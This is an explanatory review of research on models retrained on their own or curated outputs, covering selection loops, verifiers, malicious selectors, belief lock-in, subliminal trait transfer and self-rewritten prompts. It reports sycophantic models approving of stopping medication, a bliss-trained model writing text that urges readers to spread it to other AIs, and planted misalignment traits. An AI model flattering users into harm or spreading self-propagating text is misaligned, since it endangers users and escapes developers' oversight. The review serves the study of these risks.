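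Selection can also preserve an answer that never occurs in the reference data. While A is rare, selection multiplies its share by 1.65, and mixing then multiplies it by λ. If λ is above 0.61, the product of the two factors is above 1 and A spreads. With no A in the reference data, the loop settles at 24% A when λ = 0.7, but A dies out when λ = 0.5. So removing an unwanted habit from the human data may not remove it from the model if users like the habit and most of the training data consists of answers they chose.

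### Selection with fixed preferences

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse retraining on selected outputs of any kind. The model generates K candidates, a user keeps one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward, and the next model trains on the kept outputs. They prove that if each new model trains only on kept outputs, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward.

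The fixed points are the distributions in which every output has the same reward r, since selection then favors no output over another. If rewards differ, each round raises the average of e^r by an amount at least proportional to its variance, so the gains shrink as the outputs become more alike.

Selection only redistributes probability among outputs that the first model could already produce, so the loop ends with the best of those, even if better ones exist. The theorem also assumes exact training. A real network may generalize from the kept examples and produce better outputs, or it may fit them badly.

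The loop moves faster when users choose from more candidates. In the two-answer example, the share of A reaches 53% after ten rounds if users see two candidates at a time, and 94% if they see very many.

When each kept output is chosen from very many candidates, selecting for ten rounds has the same effect as selecting once with rewards ten times as large. Ferbach and colleagues use this to relate selection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training assistants to give answers that people prefer. RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, and t rounds of selection give the same model as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. Each round of training on outputs that users picked from very many candidates therefore has the same effect as weakening this penalty, even though the developer never sets one.

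Reference data keeps the loop within limits. Selection from K candidates can make an output at most K times as common, because even an output that always wins has only K chances per choice. If λK is below 1, mixing in reference data more than cancels this growth, and no output can ever become more than

(1 − λ)/(1 − λK)

times as common as it is in the reference data. With four candidates and λ = 0.1, that limit is 1.5. With λ = 0.2 it is 4, and at λ = 0.25 the guarantee disappears. Ferbach and colleagues state the result as a bound on the distance between the two distributions, equal to the logarithm of this ratio. They also prove that the average of e^r stays above its level in the reference data, so the loop improves on the reference without straying far from it.

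The condition is stricter than necessary when rewards are similar. The theorem doesn't cover the two-answer loop, because that loop has unlimited candidates, but the loop still settles at 19% A with λ = 0.5.

Ferbach and colleagues tested their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the class shares still became unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward rose before levelling off.

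The second test is more worrying for developers because a selector that looks neutral may slightly favour one group of outputs, and the loop then applies that advantage every round.

### A verifier with its own errors

Many developers use a pass-or-fail test instead of a comparison. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this for linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the correct parameters, called its knowledge center, which it doesn't reveal. It accepts a generated example if the outcome is close enough to what that estimate predicts. The next model trains only on the accepted examples.

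The simplest case is a model that estimates one number. The true value is 0 and the verifier's estimate is 0.2. The model generates numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on its current estimate. The verifier accepts those between −0.8 and 1.2, and the model's next estimate is the average of the accepted numbers. The table assumes unlimited data.

| First estimate | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
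|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

All three loops converge to the verifier's estimate. The loop that starts at 1 ends up much more accurate. The loop that starts at 0.1 gets steadily worse, because its first model was already more accurate than the verifier. The loop that starts at −0.3 improves sharply in the first round, when its estimate happens to land near the truth, and then loses most of the gain.

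Yi and colleagues prove that such loops converge to the verifier's estimate in general. The distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. A stricter verifier makes the loop converge faster, but to the same estimate. In the example above, each round near the end leaves about 29% of the remaining distance. Each round would leave 77% if the verifier accepted numbers up to 2 away from its estimate, and 8% if it accepted only numbers up to 0.5 away.

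A somewhat biased verifier can still help at first. An estimate from a small real dataset has a large random error, and filtering reduces it by rejecting examples far from the verifier's estimate. Filtering also pulls the model towards the verifier's bias, so one round improves the model if it reduces the random error by more than it adds bias. Over many rounds the random error disappears, leaving the verifier's bias.

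In an experiment with handwritten digits, researchers trained a small image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs for each digit that a verifier scored as most realistic. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, the best resulting model scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The improvement came from the verifier, which had trained on those 60,000 images and passed information to the generator through the images it accepted. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with weak ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

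Yi and colleagues had SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, summarize news articles over 15 rounds of retraining, and kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on new articles rose and then levelled off, while retraining without the filter brought no clear gain. Because the filter relied on human-written summaries as correct answers, the test gives little evidence about filters that make errors of their own.

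A pass-or-fail test also reduces variety less than a ranking does. Suppose the model in the example starts at the verifier's estimate and also learns the spread of the accepted numbers. In the first round, 68% of its numbers pass, and the standard deviation of the next model falls from 1 to 0.54. In the next two rounds, 94% and then 97% pass, and the spread narrows more and more slowly because the verifier rejects so few numbers. A selector that always keeps the top tenth discards the other 90% every round, however good they have become.

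Yi and colleagues point out that their analysis assumes a single correct set of parameters, which may not exist for natural language.

### Dishonest selectors

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier paper by Wei and Zhang, which showed that noisy or malicious selection can systematically move a model away from what its users want. Real data makes the loop more robust.

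The two-answer example, without reference data, shows how many attackers it takes to change the outcome. Ordinary users still prefer A by a reward of 0.5, but attackers who prefer B by a reward of 3 now make some of the selections. If attackers make 5% of the selections, A's share levels off at 92% instead of approaching 100%. If they make 20%, it levels off at 53%, and if they make more than 41%, A disappears. The attackers' influence exceeds their share of the selections because their preference is stronger. They usually keep a B even when B is rare, whereas ordinary users often keep whichever answer is more common.

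### Selection in several models at once

Models also train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on real data, both models' outputs, and outputs that people have selected. The paper proves that the pair converges to a single stable point if both models use enough real data in each round. Like the basic theorem of performative prediction, the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which language models don't have.

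More selection by a model's own users brings its outputs closer to what they want when the loop contains only that model, but it can do the opposite when the loop contains two models. Suppose a text model writes captions for pictures, and an image model learns to draw from those captions. People select the more accurate captions, which also tend to be longer, so the text model becomes one unit more accurate and its captions one unit longer. The image model then trains on the longer captions and draws more cluttered pictures. When the text model retrains on these pictures, it loses two units of accuracy for each unit of caption length. The loop settles with the text model one unit less accurate than it would have been without selection, even though people chose correctly every time and accuracy rose in the first round.

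Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the net effect, which combines the direct push from selection with all the effects that return through the other model. In their numerical text-and-image example, selection pushes in a good direction but lowers the final score. Retraining would never reach the fixed point in that example, because each time a deviation passes through both models, one component of it changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.64. The reversal can also occur when retraining does settle, as in the caption loop above.

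In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with a selector that favoured warm colours and the other with one that favoured cool colours. Raising the share of selected images in the warm model's training data from 50% to 60% improved its score when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it when that proportion was higher. Mixing opposed preferences can therefore undermine selection, which is less surprising than the caption example.

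In one experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, were trained entirely on each other's data. One copy summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each improved on the kind of text the other normally handles, but its score on its own task hardly changed. A developer who tested either model only on its own task would not have noticed how much the other's data had changed it.

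### When preferences follow the model

What people see also affects their preferences. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant later shifted their opinions on the topic.

In their own model, a preference vector describes how much users like each feature of an output. The reward for an output is the match between its features and this vector, multiplied by a sharpness τ that sets how consistently users pick their favourites. After each round, the preference vector moves a fixed fraction of the distance, called the drift rate, towards the average features of what the model now produces.

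The next table applies these rules to answers A and B, which share no features, with τ = 1. Users initially prefer A by 0.5, but the first model gives A only 10% of the time. All training data consists of selected answers.

| Round | Share of A, fixed preferences | Drift rate 2% | Drift rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% | 34% |
| 10 | 94% | 90% | 38% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | 11% |
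| long run | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At a drift rate of 10%, A peaks at 39% in round 9 and then declines, because users have seen mostly B and come to prefer it. So if preferences drift quickly, an answer that was common from the start can beat one that users originally liked better. Wei and colleagues write that any item with even a slight advantage in reward eventually dominates, which is true when preferences are fixed.

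If the model trains only on selected outputs, Wei and colleagues prove that each item has its own fixed point, where the model produces only that item and users' preferences match it completely. Nearby states converge to this point, and they call this convergence winner lock-in. It fails if another item has exactly the same features, because probability can then shift between the two with nothing to correct it. The proof covers only cases where one item already dominates the output. If no two items have features in common, that item must make up more than seven eighths of the output at the start, and users' preferences must already be close to it.

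With enough reference data, every loop ends at the same single equilibrium, whatever the first model and the users' first preferences were. The proof requires

λ·(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)·(2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly selection passes on a change in the model, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) does the same for a change in preferences. At τ = 5, the value in their main experiments, only about one training example in ten billion may be synthetic.

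This is a worst-case bound, and for two items the exact threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose the reference data contains equal amounts of A and B, and users see very many candidates. The only resting point is 50% each as long as λ is at most 1/(1 + τ/2), which is 29% at τ = 5. Above that threshold, the even split is unstable, and the item with an early lead ends up with the larger share. With λ = 0.5 and τ still at 5, the loop settles at either 73% or 27% A, depending on where it starts, so using half reference data prevents a complete takeover by either item.

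### Experiments with drifting preferences

Wei and colleagues retrained an image model on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds with a drift rate of 1%. In each round they generated 10,000 images and selected 5,000. When all the training data came from the model and users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data were real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equal under either initial preference. When half were real, the share of airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

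These runs support the claims that selection causes takeover and that reference data limits it. They are weaker evidence about drifting preferences. At a drift rate of 1%, about 82% of the users' original preference remains after 20 rounds, so these runs are nearly a test of fixed preferences. At a drift rate of 30%, takeover still happened, but more slowly. The runs with 90% real data also don't confirm the single equilibrium, because the users' preferences didn't have time to reach it.

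A second type of image model showed the same pattern, with airplanes at 58% to 59% after ten rounds in three separate runs. GPT-2, retrained on news articles in four categories, produced over 90% sports articles by round 10 when users initially preferred sports and the training data contained no real articles. Including more real articles reduced that share. But even when GPT-2 trained only on real articles, a quarter from each category, it didn't produce the categories equally often, and the shares fluctuated from round to round.

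Wei and colleagues also use reference data to steer the loop. A class keeps at least an 8% share of the output if reference examples of it make up 8% of the training set. With λ = 0.67, reference data is a third of the training set, so about 24% of the reference data must come from that class. They protected frogs, horses, ships and trucks this way, and all four stayed above 8% after 20 rounds. With an equal mix of all ten classes at λ = 0.5, all four fell below 8%. The designed reference data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes had no protection. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same method to filter out content deliberately.

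The selector can also change in other ways. Wei and colleagues report that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan study a loop in which people's preferences stay fixed but the reward model that stands in for them is re-estimated, and training the language model can corrupt that estimate.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Users may also adopt beliefs from a model that learned those beliefs from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with new evidence. This can happen without anyone choosing which outputs are kept, because people and the model each treat the other's opinion as independent evidence, though it isn't.

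In their formal model, n people use one language model, and everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements.

1. Each round, the language model combines what it knows with the users' stated beliefs. It gives each user's belief a weight of u, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as its own.
2. Each user combines their own measurements with the language model's stated belief, at a weight of v.
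3. The language model's belief already contains the users' beliefs, so each user counts their own evidence twice. The language model then learns from the result and counts it again.
4. A piece of evidence that travels from the users to the language model and back returns with n·u·v times its original weight.

If n·u·v is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add weight only slowly. The first few beliefs therefore outweigh everything learned later, and the shared estimate settles on a wrong value with probability 1. If n·u·v is at most 1, the estimate converges to the truth. The product plays the same role as the feedback strength *b*. Over 50 trips, the weight of old evidence grows 117-fold at 1.1 and falls to 0.5% of its starting value at 0.9. In the simulations by Qiu and colleagues, all 15 runs at 1.1 ended at a false value, whereas runs at 0.9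 approached the truth.

With 100 users, trust levels of just over 0.1 on both sides cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalised models would not remove the danger, since each user would then have a small echo chamber. But with a single user the condition becomes u·v > 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself.

A simulation of how this might look in language used GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One topic was whether people will remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring in time. In each round, another copy of the model played an expert who read all the opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views. The opinions on Ginsburg started in two opposed groups and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds.

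The simulation shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but the prompts told the simulated people how far to trust the expert, for example with "high trust". In the formal model, the result depends entirely on the level of trust, so the simulation can't show whether real users trust a chatbot enough for the mechanism to work. Copies of a single language model may also agree with each other more readily than people do.

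Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out. They call this the first real-world evidence for such a loop, but in some cases diversity rose over time, perhaps because users learned to do more with the models.

There are several reasons to doubt that the hypothesis describes what will happen:

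- The theorem proves that the final estimate is wrong but not by how much. If 100 users make independent errors, their early average is already much more accurate than any one of them, and locking it in may do little harm. The danger is greater if the users have a prejudice in common.
- Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust usually falls as a group grows, so a large n doesn't guarantee that the product exceeds 1.
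- They also name forces that work against lock-in, such as people checking facts and models gaining abilities from sources other than people. How these interact with the loop is an open question.
- The closest precedent is the echo chamber on recommendation platforms. Experiments and observational studies there have found effects in both directions, and systematic reviews have not reached a firm conclusion.
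- A new GPT release can also change who uses the service and what they use it for. A drop in diversity after a release therefore doesn't show that the model had learned users' beliefs and returned them, and less varied messages don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs.

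## Do a language model's tendencies change when it is retrained on its own outputs?

In theory, a language model that exactly learns the distribution of its own unfiltered outputs keeps all its tendencies. Real training is inexact, so a tendency could fade or grow even without filtering. Roe and colleagues test this in their planted-trait experiments.

### Seven planted traits

| Trait | Example of an answer that shows it |
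|---|---|
| Bliss | Assures a lonely user that "the Spiral sees all" |
| Misalignment | Recommends putting a whole work bonus into one start-up |
| Hopelessness | Tells the user that a coin flip would be more reliable than its own advice |
| Lucky | Promises that a "golden thread" will guide the user |
| Sycophancy | Praises a plan to replace all one's books with rocks |
| NVIDIA bear | Warns that NVIDIA's share price is a bubble |
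| Misanthropy | Claims that humanity won't survive because of love |

To instill a trait in a model, Roe and colleagues trained it on a small set of examples like these, written by a language model. This seed model then produced the training data for the next model, and so on. The researchers used three training methods. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Method | Training data in each round | Models | Traits |
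|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The latest model's answers to people asking for advice | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.3-70B | All but misanthropy |
| Document fine-tuning | Documents that the latest model wrote from a neutral opening phrase | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen3-8B and 32B | Bliss, misalignment, NVIDIA bear |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers in which the latest model's answer beats the original model's | Qwen3-4B | Bliss, lucky, misalignment, misanthropy |

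In supervised and document fine-tuning, each round normally restarted from the original model's weights, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the training text.

To measure a trait, Roe and colleagues asked each model 12 open-ended questions, such as when to start a new project. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in some round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise between runs. The rule can miss growth in a trait that starts above 85, and it counts a trait as amplified even if its score later falls.

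### Imitation mostly preserves or erodes a trait

When each model was trained only to imitate its predecessor's text, traits rarely grew stronger, and whether they did depended on small details. In one set of supervised runs, the lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it faded almost to zero by the sixth round. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 examples per round, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

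Document fine-tuning gave similar results. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, five of them for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per round and held steady or faded with 50.

Chance can explain much of this sensitivity. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Over four rounds, with nothing to correct them, these errors typically add up to about 18 points, which is more than the threshold. With 1,000 examples, the typical error is 1.6 points per round.

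The fading has a different cause. A model that restarts from the original weights returns to the original tendencies, and a few dozen examples may not move it all the way back to its predecessor's. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies a related result from research on language evolution to language models. If each learner in a chain combines its prior expectations with what the previous learner produced, the chain ends up at the prior expectations, whatever the first learner knew.

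For example, suppose a learner's prior expectations count as much as ten examples. If it learns from n new examples, it keeps a fraction n/(n + 10) of the previous learner's difference from those expectations. With 30 examples per round, three quarters of the difference remains after one round and 0.3% after 20 rounds. With 1,000 examples per round, 82% remains after 20 rounds. A trait can therefore seem permanent in a short experiment with plenty of data when it is in fact slowly fading.

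Guo and colleagues retrained two language models with 7 billion parameters for ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time. They scored how consistently the generated text expressed similar meanings with similar grammar. When retraining started from ordinary text, the score rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. When it started from artificially regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The final scores were close despite the different starting texts, as one would expect if the base model determines where retraining leads. But the experiment measured grammar, and a model's values may change differently.

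One planted trait might have a further advantage on the open web. After bliss training, Qwen3-8B wrote a document that asked readers to share it and told them that the pattern would grow when another AI repeated a certain phrase. Nobody could share anything in the experiment, but online, text that prompts readers to copy it would appear more often in the next crawl, which is a form of selection.

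### Does the growth replicate?

Roe and colleagues took settings in which a trait had grown under supervised fine-tuning and repeated the runs with new random seeds, which determine the examples each run samples and their order in training.

| Trait | Runs that grew, same seed model | Runs that grew, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
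| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the previous weights | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The second column overstates how fragile the growth is. Roe and colleagues explain that planting a trait can be very sensitive to the number of examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and 18 examples raised it past 80. Many of the retrained seed models therefore never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The first column is better evidence about growth, and it shows that growth depends heavily on the trait. Excluding hopelessness, the trait grew in only 7 of 110 runs.

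Hopelessness grew about as often when each model continued from the previous weights as when it restarted. In a separate test of document fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, continuing from the previous weights produced no clear growth, so continuing isn't enough by itself to make a trait grow.

### Preference training that continues from the last model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always took the chosen answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, as if users consistently preferred the newer version. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, reaching an extreme in some runs, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When each round restarted from the original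 weights, the traits mostly stayed the same.

A simple calculation shows why the starting weights matter a lot. Let the gap be a model's log-odds of showing the trait minus the original model's. Preference training adds to this gap k times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, where k is the strength of one round of training.

1. If the latest model has a gap of g, its answers have a gap of g too, and the rejected answers have a gap of 0. The push is therefore k·g.
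2. A model that continues from the latest weights starts at g and ends at (1 + k)·g. The gap grows for every positive k, however small.
3. A model that restarts from the original weights starts at 0 and ends at k·g. The gap grows only if k is above 1.

With imitation, a restarted model recovers a fraction c of the gap, and a model that continues training does not change, because the data already matches it. The table shows the gap over ten rounds if c = 0.8 and k = 0.3.

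| Training in each round | Restart from the original weights | Continue from the latest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the latest model | falls to 11% | unchanged |
| Prefer the latest model to the original | falls below 0.01% | grows 14-fold |

In terms of the linear loop, the feedback strength *b* is c, 1, k and 1 + k in these four cases.

Restarting protects the model only while each round's push is weak. DPO has a setting β that penalises departures from the model that starts the round, and under exact training k would equal 1/β. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, which would make k at least 2.5, so traits would keep growing even in a restarted model. Their restarted models didn't behave this way, probably because each round made a single pass over a small set of pairs (40 to 160 in most runs) at a low learning rate. A trait grew in only one restarted configuration,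 which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate instead of a falling one. Even then, the trait's score stopped rising after the second round, perhaps because a limited number of training steps can move a model only so far from its starting weights. Roe and colleagues suggest that developers limit how many rounds of preference training build on one another. That looks sensible, but a developer who restarts each time and trains much harder could still see growth.

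In another variant, the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original, and traits again grew reliably. In the calculation, each increase is then k times the previous one, so the gap levels off if k is below 1. With k = 0.3, it levels off at 1.4 times its size in the seed model.

Real preference data usually pushes less consistently. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models support, oppose or stay neutral on topics such as immigration. It finds that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets often express nearly the same values, so training on them provides little signal to change a stance. Under DPO on one such dataset, no stance shifted by more than 13 percentage points on the three reported topics, but two other preference methods moved support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. Preference training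 could reshape a model's stances when the pairs were built to differ clearly in values.

Roe and colleagues built every pair to differ in the trait, so their result shows what consistent pressure toward a trait can do, but not how consistent that pressure is from real users. They consider sycophancy the natural candidate for such pressure, since users may consistently prefer agreeable answers.

### Traits that grow at the expense of coherence

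Amplifying a trait often damaged the model. One supervised run reached roughly the maximum score for luckiness while producing almost nothing but luck-related emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry" or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues regard this damage as a natural defence, since a developer would notice a model that writes only emojis.

The defence is weaker under continued preference training. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high, although sentences were very short by the fourth round. In most of those runs, the number of plausible next words rose along with the trait, so the model wasn't simply repeating one phrase. That number fell sharply in the three lucky runs where coherence broke down.

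Sycophancy is an exception even under supervised fine-tuning. The amplified models became formulaic, repeating templates of praise, but they stayed fluent. They approved of maxing out credit cards, stopping medication and replacing surgery with essential oils. A user who wanted approval might not notice anything wrong. Sycophancy, the trait users are most likely to reward, can therefore grow without making the model obviously broken.

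Several features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to commercial models. The datasets were far smaller than a large developer would use, every prompt was a single message, and the models came from only two families. Twelve questions can't cover all the ways a trait might appear. For NVIDIA bear, the judge scored caution in general, because the original trait was so narrow that it was unlikely to survive many rounds. Roe and colleagues note that open-ended requests for advice probably make growth more likely than other prompts would.

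### Biases that nobody planted

Restarting from the original weights weakens a planted trait because the original model lacks it, but each restart brings back any bias the original model already has. In a 2024 theoretical paper summarised by Roe and colleagues, Ren and others use the same theory of learning chains to prove that repeated training amplifies biases in the model's prior expectations. They also report an experiment in which preference training amplified a bias about the length of answers.

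This may help explain why an earlier study of political bias had a different result. According to Roe and colleagues, Wang and others showed in 2025 that a political bias grows when GPT-2 is repeatedly trained on political documents it wrote. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than most of the models in the newer experiments, and the earlier study followed one kind of bias, so neither result refutes the other.

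*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies gender bias in repeatedly retrained models. In one of its tests, Bias in Bios, a model identifies people's occupations from short biographies, and the equal-opportunity gap measures how unevenly it succeeds for men and women. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 over repeated rounds of training on human-written text, but reached 14 to 20 on synthetic text, depending on how the models generated the text and how the rounds were organised. The gap generally grew before scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell significantly.

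The gap didn't widen in the runs on human text, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. It is also consistent with closed loops losing rare content, which could include biographies of women in jobs that few women hold.

A model's values can also pass to a different model in a single round. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on WildChat, a set of conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. This raised Llama-3-3B's probability of taking a neutral position on immigration by 38 points, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. They attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

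### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the WildChat case, anyone reading the data could see the neutral answers. In 2025, Cloud and others described a less visible way for tendencies to pass between models, which they call subliminal learning. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model only on the numbers. Sometimes the student became obsessed with cats too, and even answered questions with cat puns. Cloud and others found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and others found it in a small Gemma model from Google.

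Shared starting weights can explain how number sequences could pass a preference from one model to another. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0. Its output on number sequences is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for cats is w₂.

1. Training on cats raises the teacher's w₂ to 1. Its output on number sequences also rises to 1, because the two behaviours share a weight.
2. The student starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, because they contribute equally to the output.
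3. The student's liking for cats is now 0.5, half of the teacher's, although it has only seen numbers.

The same reasoning holds for any network if the changes are small and the loss is squared error. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights and J the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs. The teacher's outputs change by J·d. One gradient step towards them changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJ·d, and the component of this step along d is proportional to ‖J·d‖², which is never negative. The student therefore either moves towards the teacher along d or doesn't move along d at all, whatever the training prompts are about.

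The argument requires both models to start from the same weights. If the student started from different weights, its output on numbers might share weights with some other tendency, or w₂ might reduce the student's liking for cats. Learning the teacher's numbers could then have any effect on the student's preferences.

The channel can affect only retraining loops that meet this condition. A company meets it when it updates an assistant by training copies of one base model on each other's output. The restarted runs of Roe and colleagues also met it, because every model began from the same weights as its predecessor. Checking the generated text for visible signs of a trait wouldn't stop the trait from passing through the channel. Training a new model from scratch does not meet the condition, though the new model can still learn whatever its predecessor's text openly expresses.

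As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The calculation with J gives the direction of the student's movement but not its size, so the movement could be too small to notice when a developer trains all the weights. Roe and colleagues used LoRA for all three training methods, so if this is right, a trait that seems to survive many rounds in their experiments might fade faster under full training.

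### Models that rewrite their own prompts

A model can also influence its future behaviour without training, by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions it receives at the start of every conversation. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studied such a loop in 54 runs with fixed weights. Most of its measurements concern the values stated in the prompts rather than how the models behave.

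Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or ended the run by declaring that no further change was needed. Most runs were limited to 20 versions. Six models each made three runs under each of three instructions. One instruction asked for a better version of the model, one asked for a happier version, and one set no goal.

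To check whether the changes in the "better version" runs made a difference, Stroganov generated new answers to the models' own test questions under an old prompt and its replacement. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer in each pair was better. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a pair as unclear if the verdict changed.

| Model | Runs the model ended itself | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Unclear |
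|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Every run of both Claude models produced a declaration of convergence, compared with 11% of GPT-4o runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped. About 30% of the distinct words in each new prompt were new, but the judge couldn't reliably tell the answers apart, so the behaviour apparently didn't change.

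Declaring convergence is a decision to stop, and it doesn't show that another round would have left the prompt unchanged, as a fixed point requires. The Claude models' good results in the table come mostly from replacing an empty prompt with a first draft. Only six comparisons tested their later changes. Two showed improvement, two showed a decline and two were unclear.

Other runs behaved more like the loops in the theory. In one run aimed at happiness, Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of personas, including the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. Each one criticised its predecessor, and the main ones returned every four or five versions. GPT-5.1's happiness prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 as the model kept adding permissions to feel content. In the same setting, GPT-4o gradually dropped every reference to being an AI.

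Stroganov also compared the values in the final prompts. He looked for 14 groups of value words, such as those for honesty or curiosity, and measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of groups in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.59 between prompts by the same model and 0.48 between prompts by different models. Randomly shuffling the model labels gave a same-model average of about 0.49, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it isn't large. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model. The values weren't entirely stable within runs, since 22 of the 54 runs dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that were in an earlier version of the prompt.

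Stroganov ran each model only three times per instruction, and the model under test also judged the comparison of answers. Each company adds defaults that he couldn't observe. Claude helped write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias.

He also asked five of the models directly about their values, outside the loop. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to the other models' answers, though for Grok-4 the margin was only 0.03. One would expect this, since the loop passes on only text and starts from the same weights in every round.

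## What would a fixed point imply for the values a model ends up with?

The theorems about retraining concern probabilities, such as how often a model writes "tea" or flatters its user. They apply to a model's values only if two premises hold.

1. Behaviour: the way a model distributes its responses in each context fully captures its values. If it points out the flaw in a bad business plan 90% of the time, it is 90% candid in that context, and there is nothing more to know about its candour there.
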